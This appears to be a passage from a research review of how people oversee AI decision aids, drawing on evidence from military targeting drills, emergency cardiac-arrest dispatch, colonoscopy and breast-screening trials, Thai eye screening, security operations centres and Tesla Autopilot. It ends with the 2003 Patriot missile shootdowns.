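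That would make the new process 40 to 60 times faster. However, the time given for the old process is one officer's estimate, and CBS News did not report any timed comparison. Communications, staffing and procedures may also have changed in five years, so it isn't clear how much of the time saved came from AI. CBS News also did not report whether the target was the right one or how much of the three minutes the person spent checking it. More than a dozen defence contractors were showing products and competing for contracts at the exercise, so they had good reason to show their systems at their best. The drill is still evidence that a distant headquarters could use the system to support a strike decision, which the Las Vegas events did not test.

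### A workshop and a test

The organisers of DASH have a good case that it differs from a scientific trial. Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that they wanted to study human decision-making and learn how quickly industry could supply useful tools. They were also testing the Air Force's map of the decisions that battle managers make. Getting new software approved for classified networks can take months, so an unclassified site lets companies and allies take part much sooner. Ohlund acknowledged that the tools had "just grasped the edge" of generating courses of action, and told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

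To improve the software, it makes sense for developers to watch battle managers at work and make changes overnight. An operator who finds a bad recommendation on Monday has helped if the developers fix its cause by Friday. But Friday's score then describes a tool that the developers have just adjusted to those operators and that scenario. To estimate how it would perform elsewhere, testers would have to stop changing it and give it to new crews with new problems, as in a formal operational test.

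The DASH events are good evidence that developers can, in two weeks, build tools that generate options much faster than people can. They don't show that a force using the tools would win more battles or lose fewer people, because the public results cover the speed, number and quality of plans. A plan that looks valid to a judge can still fail against an enemy who responds unexpectedly. The planners in Las Vegas also had documents listing how likely each missile or jammer was to succeed, and those probabilities would be much less certain in combat.

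The events also cannot show how much people would rely on the tools after months of use, because a short demonstration may not include even one serious failure. Operators might come to check the tools' plans less, or they might refuse to use the tools at all. The War Zone reports that in earlier tests by the US defence research agency DARPA, at least one fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced that it would endanger him. An event is unlikely to reveal how often that would happen if its participants' job is to try out the software.

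## Medical AI measured in trials and again in routine care

Hospitals and emergency services usually find out later who was ill, so medical researchers can count mistakes that a command post might never discover. They have also tested similar tools on stored records, in randomised trials and in everyday care. Alerts for cardiac arrest did little to help emergency dispatchers. AI for colonoscopy has helped in many trials but less reliably in everyday use, and recent AI for breast screening seems to have helped in both trials and everyday use.

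### An alert for cardiac arrest

Each minute without resuscitation after a cardiac arrest lowers the chance of survival by about 10%, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021). A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to do chest compressions, but dispatchers in Copenhagen were missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests. The company Corti built software that transcribes the call and estimates the likelihood of cardiac arrest.

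Blomberg, Folke and colleagues ran the software on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, 918 of which involved cardiac arrests (*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, 2019).

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

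The software detected 117 cardiac arrests that the dispatchers missed, and missed only 10 that they recognised. A dispatcher who acted on every alert would therefore miss far fewer arrests, but would also send more ambulances to people who were not in cardiac arrest.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of the same software on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software detected a possible arrest, the dispatcher was randomly assigned to see an alert or not. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the software was right. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests with an alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without one (90.5%), a difference that was not statistically significant. They were no faster with the alert, and they gave instructions for chest compressions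 about as often (65% with it, 62% without).

The software performed as well on live calls as it had on the recordings. It recognised 85.0% of all the cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. The lack of a clear benefit must therefore come from how the dispatchers responded to the alerts or how the trial measured the benefit.

### Why the alerts made so little difference

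An alert can only help on calls where the dispatcher would otherwise have missed the cardiac arrest. Without alerts, dispatchers missed 9.5% of the arrests that the software detected. At that rate, they would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the alert group, but they missed 22. The alerts may have prevented about 8 misses. In the 22 missed cases, a correct alert was on the screen, which is underreliance if the dispatcher saw the alert and dismissed it.

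Dispatchers' habit of dismissing alerts was understandable, because about 82% of them were false. But missing an arrest can be fatal, which is worse than sending an ambulance unnecessarily, so dispatchers should sometimes follow an alert that is probably wrong. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that following every alert, including those the trial suppressed, would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests. Dispatchers would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Fewer than 10% of these patients generally survive, so recognising 54 more arrests might save a handful of lives. That could well be worth the extra ambulances, but the trial did not measure survival or delays to other patients.

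The trial also did not test why dispatchers failed to act on correct alerts. Zicari and colleagues, who included two of the trial's researchers, suggested that the dispatchers may not have trusted the alert or paid enough attention to it. They also suggested alert fatigue as a possible cause, in which people stop responding because there are too many alerts. That seems unlikely, because the trial displayed 2,581 alerts over 16 months to about 65 dispatchers, or roughly two and a half a month each. More plausibly, the dispatchers learned that the alerts were usually wrong, or saw too few to learn how to use them. They were prepared through an hour-long session at a staff meeting and a one-month pilot. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have given the dispatchers more education.

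The instructions for responding to an alert may also have mattered. The trial report states that a dispatcher who heeded an alert had to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately, but according to Zicari and colleagues, dispatchers were told to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. People in cardiac arrest sometimes gasp, and callers can mistake this for normal breathing. A caller who has already made that mistake may give the same wrong answer again and persuade the dispatcher that the alert is false. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

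The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the analysis. Even if dispatchers with alerts had followed every correct one, the improvement would have been only 9.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the alerts could have prevented anywhere from none to most of the avoidable misses.

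The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts which calls to suspect. This would have improved their performance in the control group and hidden some of the alerts' benefit. In 2014, before they had the software, dispatchers recognised 85% of the cardiac arrests that it later detected in recordings of the calls. The rise to 90.5% in the control group is consistent with such learning, but other things could also have changed since 2014.

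More seriously, the trial could not detect errors of omission, because it randomised only calls that the software had flagged. The software missed 15% of arrests. Zicari and colleagues report that it missed more when the caller was not with the patient, did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. Dispatchers also found arrests harder to recognise when the caller was not with the patient, so the software was less reliable on calls where dispatchers needed more help.

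Copenhagen put the system into service in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial results appeared. Because the servers were too small, the software processed only 75% of calls during the trial, so technical capacity would also affect its value in routine use. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed research on AI for dispatch worldwide and still called for prospective, real-world evaluation before routine use.

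### Colonoscopy in trials and everyday practice

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for growths such as adenomas, which can become cancer. AI systems watch the video and mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate goes with fewer later cancers and deaths. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (2026) reports that doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice.

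Randomised trials have generally been favourable. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a July 2026 review, found that multiple trials and meta-analyses consistently showed better adenoma detection with AI, particularly of very small growths. It also warned of a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which may expose patients to unnecessary procedures without preventing cancer. However, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025) reported that detection rose by 12.5% with AI and unnecessary removals did not increase. This trial was quasi-randomised, meaning that its method of allocating patients was not fully random.

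Results from more ordinary practice are less consistent. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* describes a randomised trial at seven university and non-university hospitals in Europe and Canada. Experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with AI and 37.7% without it. They found more sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth, with AI (0.30 per colonoscopy against 0.19), but that difference was barely statistically significant. The analysis included 497 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection runs from about 8 percentage points worse with AI to 9 points better, so the trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Ladabaum and others also found little or no gain in a 2023 pragmatic study.

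A rollout in a rural medical centre had better results, with adenoma detection rising from 30.1% before the rollout to 35.8% afterwards, according to *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*. However, only three doctors took part, none of them a gastroenterologist, and the rise could partly reflect the doctors' added practice or a change in patients.

These results suggest that AI may help less experienced or less specialised doctors more than experts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the effect of experience more directly at three clinics in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp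 of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

All seven inexperienced doctors had a higher detection rate with AI than before they had it. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse. This difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups may have differed in ways other than experience, and they saw somewhat different patients. Even before they had AI, the inexperienced doctors found polyps in a larger share of patients than the experienced doctors did, although more of their patients had inflammatory bowel disease, and polyps were less common in those patients. A lower starting rate therefore doesn't explain why more of the inexperienced doctors improved.

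Expertise may still matter in a way these rates don't show. The AI can only mark polyps that appear on the screen. If experienced doctors already notice most of those, the polyps they miss may mostly be ones the camera never showed. This is conjecture, because the Norwegian study did not examine why doctors missed polyps.

### Does using AI make doctors worse without it?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 endoscopists were all experienced. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for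 other factors.

The study measured something important to patients, but it did not include similar centres that never introduced AI, so it cannot show whether detection would have fallen anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation, other trends over time or a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost their skill, because three months is a short time for an experienced endoscopist to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They seem more likely to have started searching differently, perhaps by waiting for the software to mark something. Fortune reported that Romańczyk speculated that overreliance was partly responsible (Rogelberg, 2025). The study didn't record where doctors looked or how their search changed, so this explanation is untested. If their habits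 did change, a warning to search carefully when the AI is off might help, but it would not restore a lost skill.

The Norwegian study provides a follow-up, and Yuichi Mori worked on both. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill after the AI was removed, and no lasting improvement either. The inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before using AI and 36.3% afterwards, but almost all of this increase arose because the doctors with higher detection rates did more of the colonoscopies in the last phase. If every doctor had returned to their original rate, the overall figure would still have been 35.8%.

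The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. A rough comparison of the two estimates gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference between them might be due to chance. The measures also differed, with the Polish study counting adenomas of any size and the Norwegian one counting polyps of at least 5 millimetres. If doctors who search less carefully mostly miss tiny growths, the Norwegian measure would not show the decline.

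The studies also differed in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI in the last phase, while the Polish centres were still using it for some colonoscopies. Doctors who switch back and forth may find it harder to resume a full search than those who know the AI is gone, but nobody has tested this either. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence on skill loss in only one study, the Polish one, although the Norwegian results had appeared four months earlier. Based on the two studies, skill loss in colonoscopy is a credible but unproven risk.

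Skill loss would also make the AI look too valuable in later trials. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before they used AI, and now find them in 28% with AI and 22% without it. A trial today would show a gain of six percentage points, although patients would be no better off than before doctors used AI.

### Breast screening, old software and new

Older computer-aided detection software marked suspicious areas on mammograms for radiologists to consider. Regulators approved it on the basis of test sets, but Fenton and others in 2007 and Lehman and others in 2015 found that it did not help in practice. Those findings are a reason for caution about relying on test sets, but they don't settle whether current AI helps, because both the software and the way radiologists use it have changed.

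The strongest recent evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's public breast screening programme. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI in MASAI scored each examination for risk and sent those at low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those at high risk to two. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

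Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and false positives did not rise significantly. The panel thought the extra detections were a genuine benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but even a small invasive cancer may grow too slowly to threaten the patient's life, so finding it isn't necessarily a benefit.

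Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screen. They include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist overlooked, so they can reveal errors of omission better than a count of detected cancers does. MASAI found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, rather than that it was better. The result is still reassuring, because a 44% cut in reading could easily have led to more missed cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was significantly higher with AI, by 6.7%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

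MASAI took place within a working screening programme, so it was already closer to routine care than a test on stored images. The German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), evaluated a larger rollout and included 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a relative increase of about 18%.

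PRAIM was observational, and radiologists chose when to use the AI. If they tended to use it on images that already looked suspicious, the AI group would have contained more cancers from the start. If they used it mainly to get through normal-looking images quickly, the study could have understated the benefit. The study's size makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gain but doesn't remove this bias. The gain was smaller than MASAI's 29%, but the studies involved different countries and ways of working, so the difference doesn't measure how much benefit was lost between trial and routine use. PRAIM is better treated as evidence that routine care can also benefit from AI.

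*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) compares trial and use more closely, following one breast screening system through a pilot at a single centre, a larger pilot and a full live rollout. The AI was added to the usual two readers, and cases it flagged were sent for another review. Across the phases, this found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 cases. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which makes AI for breast screening, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Even so, the study is one of the clearest examples of a benefit that continued after a pilot.

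Good results on stored mammograms don't guarantee that a system is ready for use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. Over 39 months of follow-up, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The live data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to change the AI's threshold for flagging a case, and they discovered this before anyone relied on its output. In Copenhagen, by contrast, the software worked as expected on live calls, but people had difficulty acting on its output.

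### What might explain the different results

Researchers have directly tested only some of the possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Cardiac arrest calls | Colonoscopy | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was less accurate in use | Tested: its accuracy held up | Not measured separately | Tested for Google's AI: its threshold needed changing |
| People did not act on correct output | Observed in 22 calls, but the reason is unknown | Conjecture | Conjecture for the older software |
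| Users differed in experience | Not tested | Compared in Norway: only inexperienced doctors gained | Not tested |
| The workflow made the output easier or harder to ignore | Conjecture | Conjecture | Conjecture: MASAI tested the AI and workflow together |
| Users differed in motivation | Conjecture | Conjecture | Conjecture |
| The patients or cases differed | Little sign of a large change | Possible | Possible in PRAIM |

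Cardiac arrests made up about 0.7% of the emergency calls in Copenhagen, and breast cancers turned up in a similar share of screening examinations. In both settings, a detector will usually produce many false alarms for each case it finds. The rarity of the condition therefore does not explain why alerts had so little effect in Copenhagen while breast screening improved.

A more promising explanation seems to be what happens after the AI flags a case. In Copenhagen, a single dispatcher saw the alert during a conversation and could ignore it, and no colleague had to review the case. In MASAI, the risk score determined how many radiologists would read the examination, so a high-risk image could get more attention before anyone was convinced it showed cancer. In the rollout by Ng and colleagues, flagged cases went to another review.

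Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept human and AI judgements more separate. Two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results, and any examination that the AI scored above a set risk threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional double reading. This arrangement prevents the AI from influencing the first two readings and makes it harder for one person who distrusts the AI to dismiss a correct flag. Jain and colleagues found a similar advantage in fact-checking when they combined judgements people had made without seeing the AI's verdict.

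Independent review may not work in every setting. A screening programme can hold a consensus meeting later, but there is no time for one during a cardiac arrest. An emergency service could send the alert to a second dispatcher, who would listen in while the first continued the call. That might help dispatchers follow more correct alerts, or it might only take a dispatcher away from another caller. To find out, researchers would have to keep the software the same and randomly vary who receives its alerts, which none of the studies described here did.

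Motivation might also matter, since people may be more willing to work with a tool that saves them effort. The AI in MASAI greatly reduced the amount of reading, while the Copenhagen alert gave dispatchers another thing to consider during an urgent call. However, the radiologists in MASAI read less because the trial changed the procedure, so their lower workload isn't evidence that they wanted to use the AI or trusted it. The lower workload could also have helped simply by leaving them more time for difficult images.

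The results may differ partly because the studies differ in size. Copenhagen's main result is based on 654 calls and doesn't rule out a worthwhile improvement, while PRAIM included more than 460,000 women and could detect a difference of one cancer per 1,000. With only 654 women, PRAIM would have been likely to find about four cancers, too few to show whether the AI helped.

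## Field observation: clinics, security centres and cars

The Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts showed that correct alerts made little difference, but it did not show why dispatchers failed to act on some of them. Field researchers try to answer questions like this by watching people use a system at work, interviewing them, or reading the software's logs. They can notice things nobody planned to measure, such as a habit that took months to form. However, they rarely have a comparison group, and the people they watch have often chosen to use the system.

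### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so clinics photograph patients' eyes to catch the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only around 200 retinal specialists, which made it a promising place for AI. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, 2018) compared a deep-learning model with human graders on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade.

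In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed Google's eye-screening system and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. They found that the clinics sometimes couldn't produce images good enough for the model. Nurses in a working clinic have to photograph whoever turns up, in whatever room they have. Observation and interviews can't show whether patients' eyesight benefited, but the reported problems are more credible because Beede worked for Google, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own product's faults.

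Bright rooms made the retina harder to photograph because pupils shrink in the light, and the software rejected images that were too poor. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, reports that 8% to 39% of images in Thailand were rejected. Patients whose images were rejected might have to travel to see a specialist, even if their eyes were healthy. A slow internet connection could also keep a nurse and patient waiting for a result.

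Rejecting poor images is reasonable, because a model that guessed might miss retinal damage, but the patients still need a diagnosis. Suppose that 100 patients have serious damage, that the model detects 95% of the cases it assesses, and that half the patients with rejected images go to a specialist, who always finds the damage. If the software rejects 8% of images, the service finds about 91 of the 100 cases. If it rejects 39%, the service finds about 77, even though the model is equally accurate. These figures are invented, apart from the rejection rates, but they show how darkening the room to get clearer images, or paying patients' bus fares to the specialist, could help patients more than improving the model.

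A larger study published later found that the model itself worked well on live patients. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020, and the model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. A specialist also read every image, which protected patients but is hard to sustain in a country with so few specialists. The system referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure doesn't show how many made an unnecessary trip, because it combines people with eye disease or poor vision and people whose images the system couldn't grade.

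The practical problems lasted longer. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2022 comment in The Lancet Digital Health, observed that slow connections and trouble with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions. Clinics may have better equipment now, so the old rejection rates are a poor guide to current systems. Anyone testing a new system should still count the patients whose images it fails to grade and find out what happens to them.

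### What security analysts asked a chatbot

A security operations centre watches an organisation's computers for intruders. Software raises alerts, most of them false alarms, and analysts decide which ones are real attacks.

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, logged 3,090 questions that 45 volunteer analysts put to the language model GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. About 31% of the questions were about computer commands, usually what a particular command did. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, and 11% were about code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of the questions. Singh and colleagues concluded that most analysts wanted evidence and context so they could decide for themselves, and recommended designing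 tools accordingly.

That recommendation may be right, but the logs only weakly support it. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and the analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. It often lacked the information needed for a sound verdict, so there was little point in asking for one. When it explained commands, it also tended to point out suspicious behaviour and recommend next steps. An analyst who asked only what a command did could therefore receive something close to a verdict, and the logs don't show how she used it.

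The analysts went from asking GPT-4 fewer than 10 questions a day between May and August 2023 to more than 30 a day in January and February 2024. The number of active analysts rose only from 18 in July to 25 in February, so much of the growth must have come from people using GPT-4 more heavily. Eleven analysts accounted for most of it, while 13 others stopped using GPT-4 after a month or two. Most of those 13 showed no sign of frustration, but one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after GPT-4 refused a request. A one-day trial would have missed both the increase in use and the analysts who stopped.

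Still, the study can't show whether the habit was a good one, because Singh and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure how quickly or accurately analysts worked. Some analysts may also have used GPT-4 because it was new. A May 2026 survey of the field, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, still described the study as an unreplicated preprint from a single organisation. CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the study, announced a follow-up in *AI cybersecurity study* covering two years of use, with analysts' own accounts of their experience.

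### An AI that drafts the verdict

AI can now do much more of the work in security centres. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the Companion, an AI system the researchers built for a university's security centre. The Companion looks up the evidence for an alert in the centre's systems and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Two of the researchers worked as analysts at the centre during the 14-month study. For the last four months, they offered the Companion to experienced colleagues, who chose which alerts to use it on.

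Banstola and colleagues compared the Companion's drafts with analysts' final reports on 108 alerts. Six analysts took part, but three handled 100 of the alerts. The analysts reused at least some of the Companion's text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%, so measuring reused text alone would have overstated their deference. eSentire's analysts, by contrast, asked for a verdict in only about 4% of their questions. The Companion supplied one every time, whether or not the analyst wanted it. How much people rely on an AI's judgement evidently depends partly on whether the tool offers it unasked.

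The published counts also show which verdicts the analysts changed:

| The Companion's verdict | Alerts | Analyst agreed | Analyst judged it less serious | Analyst judged it more serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | n/a | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | n/a |

Many of the changes look like good use of local knowledge. In 15 of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as benign, the alert concerned a type of network tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels on their own devices, which the Companion had no way to look up.

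The top row, where the analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts, is more worrying. Most alerts are false alarms, so the Companion was probably right about nearly all of these. But if it called a real intrusion benign, that case would also appear in this row as agreement between the analyst and the AI. Nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, so the study can't detect errors of omission that the analysts shared with the Companion.

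The same gap makes it impossible to calculate a catch rate. In one draft, the Companion named a suspicious web address that it had made up, and the analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from. This shows that one analyst was vigilant once, though Banstola and colleagues take it as a sign that analysts remained vigilant. To estimate how often analysts catch such errors, the researchers would also need to know how many they missed.

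### Screenshots, and signs of dependence

Analysts rarely used the Companion at first, running only three alerts through it in more than four weeks, partly because it reported its findings as text. They were used to attaching screenshots from each source to their reports, and one insisted on repeating the Companion's searches by hand. The researchers then made the Companion capture a screenshot of every page it consulted. Analysts used it on nearly half of the centre's alerts in the last four weeks of the period the researchers analysed.

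Other things had also changed, including the layout of the reports, so the screenshots may not account for all of the improvement. But they let analysts quickly check whether a search result was real, because the model could write text but could not produce images. Similarly, raters in the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues did better with quotations they could check for themselves.

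However, even a genuine screenshot of a search can't show that the AI drew the right conclusion from it. In one case, an alert's reference notes mentioned a known piece of malware as an example. The Companion looked up the malware and reported it as though it were on the computer in question.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. This figure relies on the analysts' estimates of how long the work took by hand, because no system had recorded it. One analyst took a median of 20.6 minutes per alert with the Companion. She had estimated that without it, a routine alert took 8 minutes and a complex one 20 to 30. Her recorded times included interruptions, so the Companion may still have saved her effort, but the times don't show that it did. The analysts may also have picked the alerts they expected the Companion to handle well.

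By the end, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Bainbridge's argument about unused skills is a reason to test whether such analysts get worse at investigating alerts by hand, but four months is a short time to look for that. The logs also can't show whether analysts checked the Companion's work less carefully as they got used to it. On 91 of the 108 alerts, the analyst sent it no message after the opening request, and might have read all the evidence or none of it.

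Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues had similar success in getting people to use AI in a related study, *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026). They spent six months in a multinational company's security centre, building tools with its staff. Their 18 participants included analysts, managers and members of neighbouring teams. They report that scepticism gave way to sustained use. The two studies share some researchers, and in both, the people who built the tools also judged how well they were received. The studies are good evidence that close cooperation with developers gets a tool used, but they don't show how well it would do in a centre that simply bought it.

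Neither project tested whether analysts caught fewer errors when they were busy. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes software to manage this problem on submarines. The software would estimate how busy the crew is from readings such as the boat's depth, the number of nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres, and show fewer low-risk cyber alerts at busy times.

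This is a design proposal with no participants and no data. Conklin and colleagues hypothesize that such readings predict how well people review alerts, so the paper isn't evidence that workload weakens oversight in practice. The software could also hide an alert that it had wrongly classified as minor. To guard against this, Conklin and colleagues would keep every hidden alert for a later audit and regularly make people review a sample. Those reviews would be valuable even without the rest of the system, since they would help show what the AI was missing.

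### Drivers who are supposed to keep watching

Partial automation in cars can steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Drivers are in the same position as the plant operators Bainbridge described, but they have far less training and only seconds to respond.

In 2016, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tried the company's Autopilot system and praised it in an email. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, quote him as writing, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". He had been busy with emails and calls, which he acknowledged was not a recommended use. Kahn and colleagues argue that drivers' misunderstanding of what such systems can do is a major cause of harm. That is plausible for many drivers, who may receive a new function in a software update with only optional notes to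 explain it. But McNeill presumably understood Autopilot better than almost any customer and still stopped paying attention, so better explanations might not have helped him much.

Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which drivers began to misuse or misunderstand these systems after only a few trips. In other studies, trust in the automation led some drivers to ignore warnings or react more slowly in emergencies. Drivers who had first used a more capable system tended to trust other systems just as much, including ones that might deserve it less, and a trial that gives everyone the same car for an afternoon can't detect that effect.

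Researchers can study such habits by putting cameras in people's own cars and recording where they look over weeks or months. Comparing where each driver looks with the automation on and off controls for differences between careful and careless people. However, drivers decide when to switch it on, and they may do so mostly on quiet roads where looking away is less dangerous.

Glances are also an imperfect measure of awareness, for much the same reason that the Army aviators' eye movements were. A driver can look at a stopped lorry without taking it in, or look away briefly from an empty road at little risk. Researchers would learn more by examining where drivers were looking when the automation made a mistake and how long they took to respond. If researchers started recording before drivers had the system, they could also see whether attention declined as drivers got used to it.

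### What Tesla's crashes can show

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined nearly 1,000 crashes in its investigations of Autopilot. According to Kahn and colleagues, the agency's initial investigations found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. The agency also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. This makes it hard to blame the drivers alone, because a manufacturer can design against misuse that it can foresee.

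Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 and changed their software. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on the steering function, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, the regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update. Kahn and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that it was still unclear how well the changes worked.

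These investigations are good evidence that drivers can become dangerously inattentive and that the design allowed it. They don't show whether partial automation causes more crashes than it prevents, because investigators examine only the crashes that happened. Answering that question requires crash rates, and the simplest comparison of them can be badly misleading.

Suppose that drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and four per million in towns, and that partial automation changes neither rate. If people do half their manual driving on motorways, they will have 2.5 crashes per million miles without the system. If they do 90% of their assisted driving on motorways, they will have 1.3 per million miles with it. The system appears to cut crashes by almost half, although it has no effect. A manufacturer that compares miles driven with and without its system therefore has to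 account for the type of road.

Insurers can avoid some of this by comparing claims for similar cars with and without partial automation, counting all the miles each car drives. But people who pay for the feature may differ from people who don't, and their cars may also have automatic emergency braking, which could prevent crashes by itself. A real effect could also be hard to detect. If drivers use partial automation on trips that would otherwise account for 10% of their crashes, and it prevents half of those, total crashes fall by only 5%. Distinguishing that from no effect would take a very large number of cars, as would detecting a similar increase in crashes.

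## Accident investigations

Accident investigators use recordings, logs and interviews to reconstruct a single accident, including what the machine did, how people responded, and which earlier decisions had put them in that position. Crash rates can't show how a particular crash happened. Investigators can also show how several faults combined, which an experiment that introduces only one kind of failure rarely can.

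Accident investigations usually can't show how often people catch a machine's errors, because errors that people catch seldom lead to one. Suppose an air defence system raises four false alarms during a war and its crews catch two before firing, a catch rate of 50%. If it raised 200 and they caught 198, the rate would be 99%. In both cases investigators would have two shootdowns to explain, and their reports might be much the same.

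### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to find incoming missiles and aircraft, and fires interceptors at those it classifies as hostile. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew. Fox News reported a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

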